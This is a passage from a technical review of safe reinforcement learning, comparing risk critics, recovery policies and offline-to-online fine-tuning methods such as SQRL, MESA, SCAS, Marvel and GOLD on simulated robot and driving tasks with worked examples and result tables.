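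Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a risk critic may become too pessimistic in the same way if it trains on everything an agent has done since it began acting at random. Even a careful action looks dangerous if a reckless one comes right after it in the data. The critic needs examples of danger, but it also needs examples of careful actions followed by careful behaviour. SQRL therefore uses the critic to filter the policy's actions from the beginning, and trains it on a small store of recent episodes from the filtered policy. This training takes place in a setting that tolerates failures, such as a simulator, before the agent moves on to a riskier task.

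On the new task, SQRL samples several actions, discards those above the risk threshold, and takes the least risky one if none passes. It has no separate recovery policy, but it uses a multiplier to train the main policy to propose safer actions. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell in about 5% of cases while learning to run at 0.4. An unconstrained learner fell about three times as often. When a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had practised, SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but it performed worse than the unconstrained learner because it was too cautious.

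SQRL's safety proof assumes that the earlier data cover every state and action that occurs on the new task. A robot that runs faster than ever before is quite likely to break that assumption. The proof also assumes that every non-violating state has an action that leads to another non-violating state. In a deterministic environment, this rules out infeasible states like the one 20 metres from the lorry.

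### Raising the risk estimate

The recovery policy is especially likely to choose actions whose risk the critic underestimates, because it looks for the lowest estimate. For example, if the critic rates an unlogged swerve as slightly less risky than braking, a model-free recovery policy will swerve. Recovery RL does not constrain this policy to stay close to the logged actions, and the policy takes control where mistakes do the most harm. Model-based recovery adds up estimates over several predicted states, so one wrong estimate has less effect. Thananjeyan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for its better results in block lifting.

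Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, bias the critic upwards instead. They add a term to its training loss:

α · ( E[ Q_risk(s, a) ] over logged actions − E[ Q_risk(s, a) ] over the policy's actions )

This penalty is CQL's with the sign reversed, an approach Xu and colleagues rejected for CPQ. In a table of single-step estimates, it changes an action's estimated risk by α · (π / π_β − 1), where π and π_β are the action's probabilities under the policy and in the data.

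Averaged over the policy's actions, the result is an overestimate, but estimates for individual actions can fall, which is dangerous when the log contains staged violations. With α = 0.05, suppose 95% of logged drivers held their speed at 35 metres and 5% braked, while the policy chooses each action half the time. The estimate for holding speed falls from 0.41 to 0.39, and that for braking rises from 0 to 0.45. A recovery policy trained on this critic would hold its speed and hit the lorry. CPQ's penalty could cause the same error if its detector flagged braking as unfamiliar.

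This was less of a problem in the main experiments because the agent collected its own data, so π and π_β stayed fairly close. Across five simulated tasks, including pushing a block and walking on four legs, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe methods, for similar reward. In a car navigation task, they also added 1,000 labelled steps to the data before training. All the methods then failed less often, and theirs improved the most. An upward bias can therefore work with a small log, though this test covers only one task.

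Their agent samples up to 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold. The threshold itself is very strict:

ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − failure rate in the previous round)

Here χ is the failure rate the user will accept. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a previous failure rate of 0.01, ε is 0.0002. If the failure rate rises above χ, ε is negative and no valid probability can meet the threshold, so the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate.

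The cap of 100 samples is needed because a critic that overestimates risk too much would reject every action, and the robot would stop moving. The researchers acknowledge that the cap breaks the theoretical guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. Even with χ set to zero, there were quite a few failures at first, though the average fell after about 500 episodes. Those critics started without a log, a situation pretraining is meant to avoid.

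### Demonstrating the escape

Biasing the critic can't make up for data missing from the log. Driving an agent at the nearest wall produces good data on how collisions happen but little on how to turn away from one, so the critic has to estimate the risk of turning away by generalizing from neighbouring states and actions. This seems to work in two-dimensional navigation. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the critic's estimated risk just above a wall was higher for moving down than for moving up, but how to avoid a collision is less obvious for a gripper between several blocks.

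*SEVI* (2026) has people demonstrate recoveries. On real hardware, operators recorded 200 recoveries by using remote control to bring the robot back from states near failure. The recovery policy trains offline on these with TD3+BC, a method that maximises a critic's estimate while imitating the logged actions. The policy's reward depends only on predicted risk. The imitation term discourages the swerve because no operator ever swerved. This is one way to improve offline pretraining of the recovery policy, which Thananjeyan and colleagues had named as future work.

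All the recovery-based variants in *SEVI*'s experiments share this recovery policy, so differences between them come from the critic and the hand-over rule. This comparison can't measure how much the demonstrations contribute.

*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) changes what triggers recovery. A learned world model predicts the cost of the next several steps, and a recovery action replaces the task action if the predicted cost exceeds a threshold. Because the model predicts these steps explicitly, the warning time doesn't depend on a discount, unlike in the car example. Thananjeyan and colleagues had suggested a similar look-ahead as a variant of their method. The warning's accuracy still depends on how well the model predicts the moments before a failure, and prediction errors grow with each step, as in PROCO.

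### When the robot itself has changed

A robot can change after its logs are recorded. A worn joint or weaker battery, for example, alters which actions lead to a violation, even though the definition of a violation stays the same. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna et al., 2021) adapts a risk critic to such changes using logs from several versions of a robot and a much smaller log from the current one.

The method relies on *meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights that adapt well to a new case. If θ are the critic's weights and L_i is its error on the log from version i, ordinary training on the combined logs minimises the sum of L_i(θ). MESA minimises

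Σ L_i( θ − α · ∇L_i(θ) )

which is the error that remains after one gradient step on that version's data. The resulting critic may fit no version very well at first, but a few steps on a small log are enough to adjust it. MESA then trains a recovery policy on the small log and runs Recovery RL.

In one test, a simulated running robot had lost power in one joint. MESA's critic learned from four logs of about 400,000 steps, each with a different joint disabled, and adapted to a new failure with 40,000 steps. Across five simulated tasks, MESA reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier methods while performing the tasks about as well. The advantage was largest for the running robot and a four-legged one. In navigation, a critic trained on all the logs together did nearly as well, probably because the safe routes hardly changed between versions of the task. MESA also did better than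 training on all the logs together when joints kept 50% to 95% of their power, although its logs contained only complete failures.

A quarter of the small log, or ten episodes, was enough for the running robot, but an eighth was not. The full small log contains 2,400 violating steps, so a quarter would contain about 600. These may come from far fewer separate falls, because episodes continued after a violation during data collection. Collecting them still requires letting a damaged robot act at random until it has fallen repeatedly, which could be the most expensive part of the process on real hardware.

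Luo and colleagues regard the critic's initial pessimism as an advantage, since it prevents early violations and should fade as the critic adapts to the task policy. They attribute the pessimism to training data consisting largely of violations, but by their own counts violating steps make up only 3.5% to 28% of the training logs, so much of it must come from the steps leading up to violations. Whether the pessimism fades quickly enough depends on the same generalisation as in the example of the car that braked too early.

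### Returning to states the log covers

A recovery policy is limited by the accuracy of the risk estimates in the states where it acts, and the robot may reach states for which there are no data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways this happens: the policy takes an unfamiliar action, a random transition leads to a new state, or an outside force, such as wind, pushes the robot off course. Ordinary offline training doesn't prepare the policy for such states.

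Their method, SCAS, trains the policy to return. The algorithm takes a logged step from s to s′, adds random noise to s to get an unfamiliar state ŝ nearby, and rewards the policy for choosing an action at ŝ that leads to s′. A learned dynamics model M predicts where the action leads. The policy maximises

E[ exp( α · (V(s′) − V(s)) ) · log M( s′ | ŝ, π(ŝ) ) ]

where V is the estimated future reward from a state. If a gust pushes a car 30 centimetres towards the kerb, for example, the policy has learned to steer back to where the logged cars were one step later. The exponential favours returning to good states. With α = 1, a logged step that raises V from 5 to 6 has a weight of 2.7, and one that lowers it to 4 has a weight of 0.37. Earlier methods of this kind treated all logged states as equally good destinations, which is a drawback when much of the log is poor.

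Without the noise, the same formula also keeps the policy to logged actions in logged states, so SCAS needs no separate penalty for unfamiliar actions. On a running task, its policy stayed almost entirely within logged states, while two standard offline methods drifted into states with extremely low value. Mao and colleagues also report good rewards on standard benchmarks and greater robustness to disturbances.

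These benchmarks measure reward, so they don't test whether the states SCAS returns to are safe. If the log contains violations, a state it covers may be unsafe. If the reckless drivers in a log earned the most reward, V is highest in the fast lane close to the next car, and SCAS would steer a disturbed car back there. A natural change for safe learning would be to replace V with a feasibility value or to exclude infeasible states as destinations. The noise also produces only states close to the log, so it can prepare a policy for a gust of wind but not for a car that has spun to face the traffic.

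## Fine-tuning an offline policy online

Recovery RL trains a new task policy online and uses the logged data to guard it. A more obvious use of offline training is to continue training the offline policy and its critics in the environment. Chen and colleagues found that a policy fine-tuned this way can do worse than one trained from scratch, even though it already behaves sensibly and so should need fewer episodes and cause fewer violations during training than a policy that starts out random.

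### How a head start becomes a handicap

In one experiment, a policy and two critics were trained offline with CPQ, then trained further online with SAC-Lag, which uses a Lagrange multiplier. On the BallCircle task, where a simulated ball has to move in a circle, the offline policy earned a reward of 166 at a cost of 11, under a limit of 20. After 100 online policy updates, each using three episodes of interaction, its reward had dropped to 55 and its cost to zero. After 500 updates its reward was 177, little more than at the start, while a policy that began with random weights reached 242.

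The cost critic is part of the cause. CPQ's penalty pushes the average cost estimate for unfamiliar actions towards 1.5 times the limit, or 30 here, while estimates for familiar actions are close to zero because violations are rare in the log. Suppose a familiar action has an estimated reward of 5 and an estimated cost of 0, while an unfamiliar action has a reward of 12 and a true cost of 4. With a multiplier of 0.65, the unfamiliar action's true value is 12 − 0.65 × 4 = 9.4, but the critic's cost estimate of 30 lowers it to −7.5. This is below the familiar action's 5, so the policy keeps choosing the familiar action. SAC-Lag doesn't penalize unfamiliar actions, but it learns from the actions the policy takes, so the estimate for an action the policy avoids may stay wrong for a long time.

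Offline, this caution is the whole point of the penalty. Online, it keeps the policy from collecting the data that would correct it.

### Re-evaluating the critics on the old data

Marvel, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, repairs the critics before any online training. It freezes the offline policy π₀ and runs further Bellman backups on the original log, this time without the penalty:

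Q_c(s, a) ← c + γ · E[ Q_c(s′, a′) − α_c · log π₀(a′ | s′) ],  with a′ drawn from π₀

The reward critic is trained the same way, with r in place of c and its own constant α_r. Apart from the logarithm, this is fitted Q evaluation. The logarithm raises both critics' estimates where the offline policy is unsure what to do, relative to their estimates elsewhere. The constants were 0.001 for reward and 0.0005 for cost. If the logarithm averaged 5 in magnitude at every step, it would change the estimated total reward by at most about 0.5 and the estimated total cost by at most about 0.25, so removing the penalty should matter much more than the logarithm.

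To check the result, the researchers ran the offline policy in the simulator and compared the resulting rewards and costs with the critics' estimates. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates rank state-action pairs in the same order as the rollouts, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed. Each cell gives the correlation before and after re-evaluation.

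| Critic | Rollouts start from | BallCircle | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | logged pairs | −0.39 → 0.83 | −0.51 → 0.83 |
| Reward | random pairs | −0.24 → 0.57 | −0.11 → −0.01 |
| Cost | logged pairs | 0.17 → 0.83 | −0.43 → 0.49 |
| Cost | random pairs | −0.25 → 0.36 | −0.24 → 0.13 |

Before re-evaluation, the critics rank state-action pairs very poorly, and in CarRun both rank even the logged pairs partly in reverse order. After re-evaluation, the ranking is good for logged pairs but hardly better than chance for random pairs in CarRun. The cost critic has therefore stopped predicting high costs for all unfamiliar actions, but it has not learned which of them are dangerous.

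A rank correlation also doesn't measure the level of the estimates, so a critic that is 5 too low everywhere would score a perfect 1. Offline, that error could make an unsafe policy look safe, but online training can measure the cost of whole episodes, and Marvel adjusts its multiplier from those measurements. A more worrying problem is that the comparison pools pairs from different states, whereas the policy has to choose between actions in the same state. A critic could score well by giving dangerous states higher cost estimates, even if it ranks the actions within those states poorly.

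### A multiplier that does not transfer

The multiplier also needs a starting value. CPQ can't supply one because it has no multiplier on cost. BEAR-Lag has one, but in BallCircle it was about 1,500 at the end of offline training, while SAC-Lag needed only about 0.65 in the same task. At 1,500, avoiding one unit of cost is worth more than twice the highest reward any method earned in that task.

The usual update rule corrects such a gap slowly. Suppose each update changes λ by 0.001 times the difference between the measured cost and the limit. With a cost of 0 and a limit of 20, λ falls by 0.02 per update, so getting from 1,500 to 0.65 would take about 75,000 updates. Starting from zero, λ reaches 0.65 after only ten updates if the policy has a cost of 85, but at three episodes per update, the policy runs for 30 episodes at more than four times the limit.

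Marvel replaces this rule with a PID controller, a standard device from control engineering that combines the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Leaving out the smoothing, with cost C_t in round t and e_t = C_t − l:

λ_t = max(0, K_p · e_t + I_t + K_d · D_t)

I_t = max(0, I_{t−1} + K_i · e_t)

D_t = max(0, C_t − C_{t−d})

I_t accumulates the cost above the limit, as the usual rule does, and D_t is the rise in cost over the last d rounds. Suppose the cost jumps from 20 to 80 under a limit of 20, with K_p = K_d = 0.005, K_i = 0.001 and I starting at zero. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.30, so λ rises immediately to 0.66, whereas the usual rule would give 0.06. When the cost returns to 20, the proportional and derivative terms vanish and only the integral term remains.

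The controller also adapts its own constants:

K_p ← K_p · (1 + 0.05 · (C̄ − l) / C̄)

Here C̄ is the recent average cost. K_i follows the same rule, and K_d grows when the cost fluctuates. Both K_p and K_i stay between a tenth and ten times their initial values. The researchers used the same settings in every task, and final performance changed little when they varied the adaptation rates from 0.01 to 0.5.

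The fraction in the formula can't exceed 1, so K_p grows by less than 5% per update, but it can shrink much faster. With an average cost of 1 and a limit of 20, the fraction is −19 and K_p drops to its minimum in one update. It then needs at least 48 updates to return to its initial value. This is a safety risk because a very cautious offline policy could leave the controller at its weakest just as the policy starts to explore.

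Other quantities besides multipliers can fail to carry over from offline to online training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the cost function from people's judgements, first on offline data and then from small batches of labels collected during online training. The paper warns that a parameter fixed in the offline phase may not suit the episodes the new policy produces.

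### What Marvel achieved

Chen and colleagues tested Marvel on ten robot tasks from the DSRL benchmark with a cost limit of 20 and five random seeds. They mixed the benchmark's logs with data from a random policy to control the quality of the offline training. Each pair in the table gives the reward followed by the cost. "Naive" means fine-tuning the offline policy and critics as they are.

| Task | Offline policy | Updates | Marvel | Naive | From scratch |
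|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 100 | 580 / 19.2 | 55 / 0 | 171 / 88.9 |
| BallCircle | | 500 | 604 / 19.8 | 177 / 18.5 | 242 / 10.9 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 100 | 538 / 17.0 | 384 / 64.4 | 337 / 74.3 |
| CarRun | | 500 | 548 / 18.2 | 391 / 16.9 | 294 / 7.2 |

In CarRun, the offline policy had a cost of 72, more than three times the limit. Marvel reduced it to 17 within 100 updates and lost almost no reward. Brief fine-tuning can therefore make a policy safer when it exceeds the limit, and Marvel did this much faster than the other two methods.

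The naive baseline earned more reward than training from scratch in CarRun, so starting from an offline policy doesn't always hurt. It is also unclear how naive this baseline was. According to the main text, all baselines used the adaptive controller, but according to the appendix, this one didn't.

An experiment on BallCircle shows which repairs mattered. All the versions in the table used the adaptive controller.

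| Re-evaluation before fine-tuning | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both critics | 604 | 19.8 |
| Both critics, without the logarithm | 511 | 16.9 |
| Reward critic only | 365 | 11.2 |
| Cost critic only | 64 | 5.3 |
| Both critics, starting from random weights | 1.2 | 51.0 |

Repairing only the cost critic barely helped, so the penalty on unfamiliar actions can't be the whole explanation. CPQ also distorts the reward critic, because its backups count the reward of any action that fails the cost filter as zero. The logarithm made more difference than its size would suggest, but the table doesn't show the spread between seeds, so some of the gap may be chance.

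Re-evaluation and the controller each worked poorly without the other. Re-evaluated critics with the usual multiplier rule led to a long period of high cost, and training with the controller but the old critics went about as badly as naive fine-tuning. In AntRun, however, Marvel did not improve reward or cost much.

### The price in violations

Chen and colleagues consider the re-evaluated critics' excessive optimism about unfamiliar actions an advantage online because it makes the policy explore, but they acknowledge that cost may spike early in fine-tuning. They show the spike only in graphs, but one result in their tables suggests how large it can be. In CarRun, an offline policy trained with BEAR-Lag had a cost of 17, within the limit. After 100 updates with Marvel, its cost was 60, three times the limit. It later fell to 19.2, which is within the limit again.

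The final policies also leave little margin below the cost limit. Marvel is designed to use up the gap between the offline policy's cost and the limit, so an average cost of 19 or 20 counts as success. With an average of 19.8, many individual episodes will exceed 20 unless cost varies very little between episodes.

A fair defense of Marvel is that training from scratch does more harm. Chen and colleagues plotted the best reward so far against cumulative cost, and Marvel reached any given reward at the lowest cost. That is a good reason to choose it for someone who has to train online anyway.

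Someone who cannot tolerate a single violation should not fine-tune the policy on the real system. A feedback controller raises λ in response to measured cost, so a violation has to happen before it can respond. Setting the limit to zero would make the response stronger but no earlier. Such a user could fine-tune in a simulator, if a good one exists, or look for a better offline method. Better offline methods deserve more attention than they get in the paper. A constrained decision transformer, trained only on the log, achieved a reward of 522 in BallCircle at a cost of 18.3 and 329 in CarCircle at 18.1. Marvel ended with rewards of 604 and 341. Offline training alone could therefore achieve much of what fine-tuning gained over CPQ in these two tasks, though the transformer exceeded the limit in the other four tasks of that comparison.

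A recovery policy can also help prevent violations during fine-tuning. *Failure-Aware RL* uses one in robot manipulation while fine-tuning the offline policy with PPO. When the recovery policy takes over, its action is recorded in the training data, which could bias an on-policy method such as PPO. Recovery also depends on accurate predictions of danger. In the surgical robot experiment with Recovery RL, the critic had rated the proposed action as safe before every violation.

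### Using the offline policy only as a guide

*Guided Online Distillation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does not fine-tune the offline policy. Its method, GOLD, trains a decision transformer on expert demonstrations and then freezes it. In each online episode, the transformer acts for the first h steps and a new, much smaller network acts for the rest. Training steps through a schedule of values for h, and only the small network is deployed. It runs about ten times as fast as the transformer, which matters for controlling a car.

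The new network starts its part of the episode from places a competent driver would reach, so it doesn't have to find them by trial and error. No old critic or multiplier carries over. But the training data now come from two policies, which would mislead a critic meant to evaluate only the new one. GOLD therefore uses implicit Q-learning, whose critic doesn't depend on the current policy. Cost enters as a weighted term in the reward, so this version encourages low cost but doesn't enforce a particular limit.

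The table shows three of the nine tasks, with reward followed by cost. CVPO is an online method with a cost constraint. The last row uses traffic recorded by Waymo, the self-driving company, replayed in MetaDrive.

| Task | Guide alone | Implicit Q-learning from scratch | CVPO from scratch | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 450 / 40.4 | 631 / 17.5 | 503 / 7.4 | 688 / 3.2 |
| Car-Button | 26.5 / 20.8 | 28.9 / 12.5 | 27.1 / 8.8 | 42.0 / 6.5 |
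| Waymo traffic | 133 / 1.25 | 26 / 2.57 | 113 / 1.05 | 144 / 1.15 |

On the Waymo scenes, GOLD reached its destination 73% of the time, compared with 58% for CVPO, but its constraint cost was slightly higher. Its gains were clearest in the other two tasks, but the demonstrations for those tasks came from policies trained online, so the comparison does not count part of the interaction that GOLD needed.

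GOLD also starts from a different kind of log. Its demonstrations are close to optimal and contain few dangerous situations, so the guide has hardly any examples of what to avoid. The new network has to learn about cost by incurring it. The guide opens each episode, and it is not especially safe. Its cost in Car-Circle was 40. The paper reports the final policies and some learning curves, but not the number of violations during training.

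Chen and colleagues left GOLD out of their comparison because of the size of its transformer, but they tested jump-start reinforcement learning, the scheme GOLD builds on, with a CPQ policy as the guide. It failed badly, with a final reward of 1.6 and a cost of 165 in BallCircle. This need not contradict GOLD's results, because the jump-start baseline had an unimpressive guide, a type of critic that mixed data can mislead, and a short training run. Li, Liu and colleagues found that a weaker guide usually led to lower reward, and that CVPO, which evaluates only the current policy, usually gained less from the guide than implicit Q-learning did.

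A related approach learns basic movements, or skills, offline, then freezes them and learns online only how to combine them. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) learns the skills from people's preferences. Over the first 500,000 online steps, its policy learned substantially faster than one trained from scratch.

### Whether to keep the old critic

If the offline critic is this misleading, it may be better to throw it away. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for tasks without cost constraints in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*. They train only a policy offline, by imitation. Before starting online training, they train a new critic on the old data for 0.5% of the training steps.

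On eight groups of simulated manipulation tasks, replacing the offline critic with a new one worked at least as well as keeping it. In one group of puzzles, it raised one algorithm's success rate from under 0.4 to about 0.7. On most of the other tasks, the two approaches performed similarly. The researchers' explanation is that logs for difficult tasks consist largely of failures, and long training on them spreads low values to every state. They illustrate this with a grid of 16 states in which the new critic was more accurate throughout, but they deliberately built the mismatch into that example.

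The finding may not carry over to a cost critic. A new network typically outputs values near zero, which is a harmless start when it estimates reward but makes everything look safe when it estimates cost. A poor cost estimate can also cause a crash, whereas a poor reward estimate wastes episodes. And if violations are rare in the log, a brief warm-up may miss most of them.

The closest test is the last row of the BallCircle experiment, where Chen and colleagues trained new critics on the old data and ended with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51. This is close to what critic-free pretraining does, but the result was the opposite. Both critics were replaced at once, so the test can't show which replacement caused the poor result. Chen and colleagues suggest that a new network needed more re-evaluation steps. Critic-free pretraining also keeps the old data for online training, whereas Marvel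 continues with new data alone. When Chen and colleagues added the old data to the online training data of plain SAC-Lag, cost went far over the limit, so keeping the data is not enough by itself.

Re-evaluation has its own failures. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, used it for reward before Marvel did, and found that policies trained on re-evaluated critics soon collapsed and never recovered. The action that such a critic values most is not necessarily the one that the offline policy is most likely to choose, so the critic can pull the policy in the wrong direction. The remedy is to trust the policy's favourite action â and cap the others:

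Q_r(s, a) ≤ Q_r(s, â) − α · ( log π₀(â | s) − log π₀(a | s) )

Suppose α = 0.5, the policy's most likely action has a probability of 0.6 and a value of 10, and another action has a probability of 0.01 and an estimated value of 14. The cap lowers the 14 to about 8. A version for cost would set a minimum, so that no rare action could have a lower estimated cost than the most likely action. That would reduce the risk of a spike but bring back some of the caution that slowed naive fine-tuning.

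*Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) proposes a method that keeps the offline value estimates that prove accurate online and rejects the others. In a small test problem without constraints, this reduced the reward lost during learning by 15.6% compared with a standard online method. If the method were applied to cost estimates, however, the agent might have to take an action to find out that it is more dangerous than estimated.

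One option is to replace only the reward critic and keep the penalised cost critic to restrain the policy. The "reward critic only" version of Marvel did roughly this. In BallCircle it more than doubled the offline policy's reward at a cost of 11.2, but in CarRun its cost rose sharply past the limit. The rank correlations suggest a reason, because the old cost critic's ranking of logged pairs had a weak positive correlation with the correct order in BallCircle and a negative one in CarRun. Checking the critic's ranking before fine-tuning requires running some episodes with the unchanged offline policy, which Chen and colleagues avoid because of the extra interaction. If that policy is already within its cost limit, those episodes should be much less risky than the exploration during fine-tuning.
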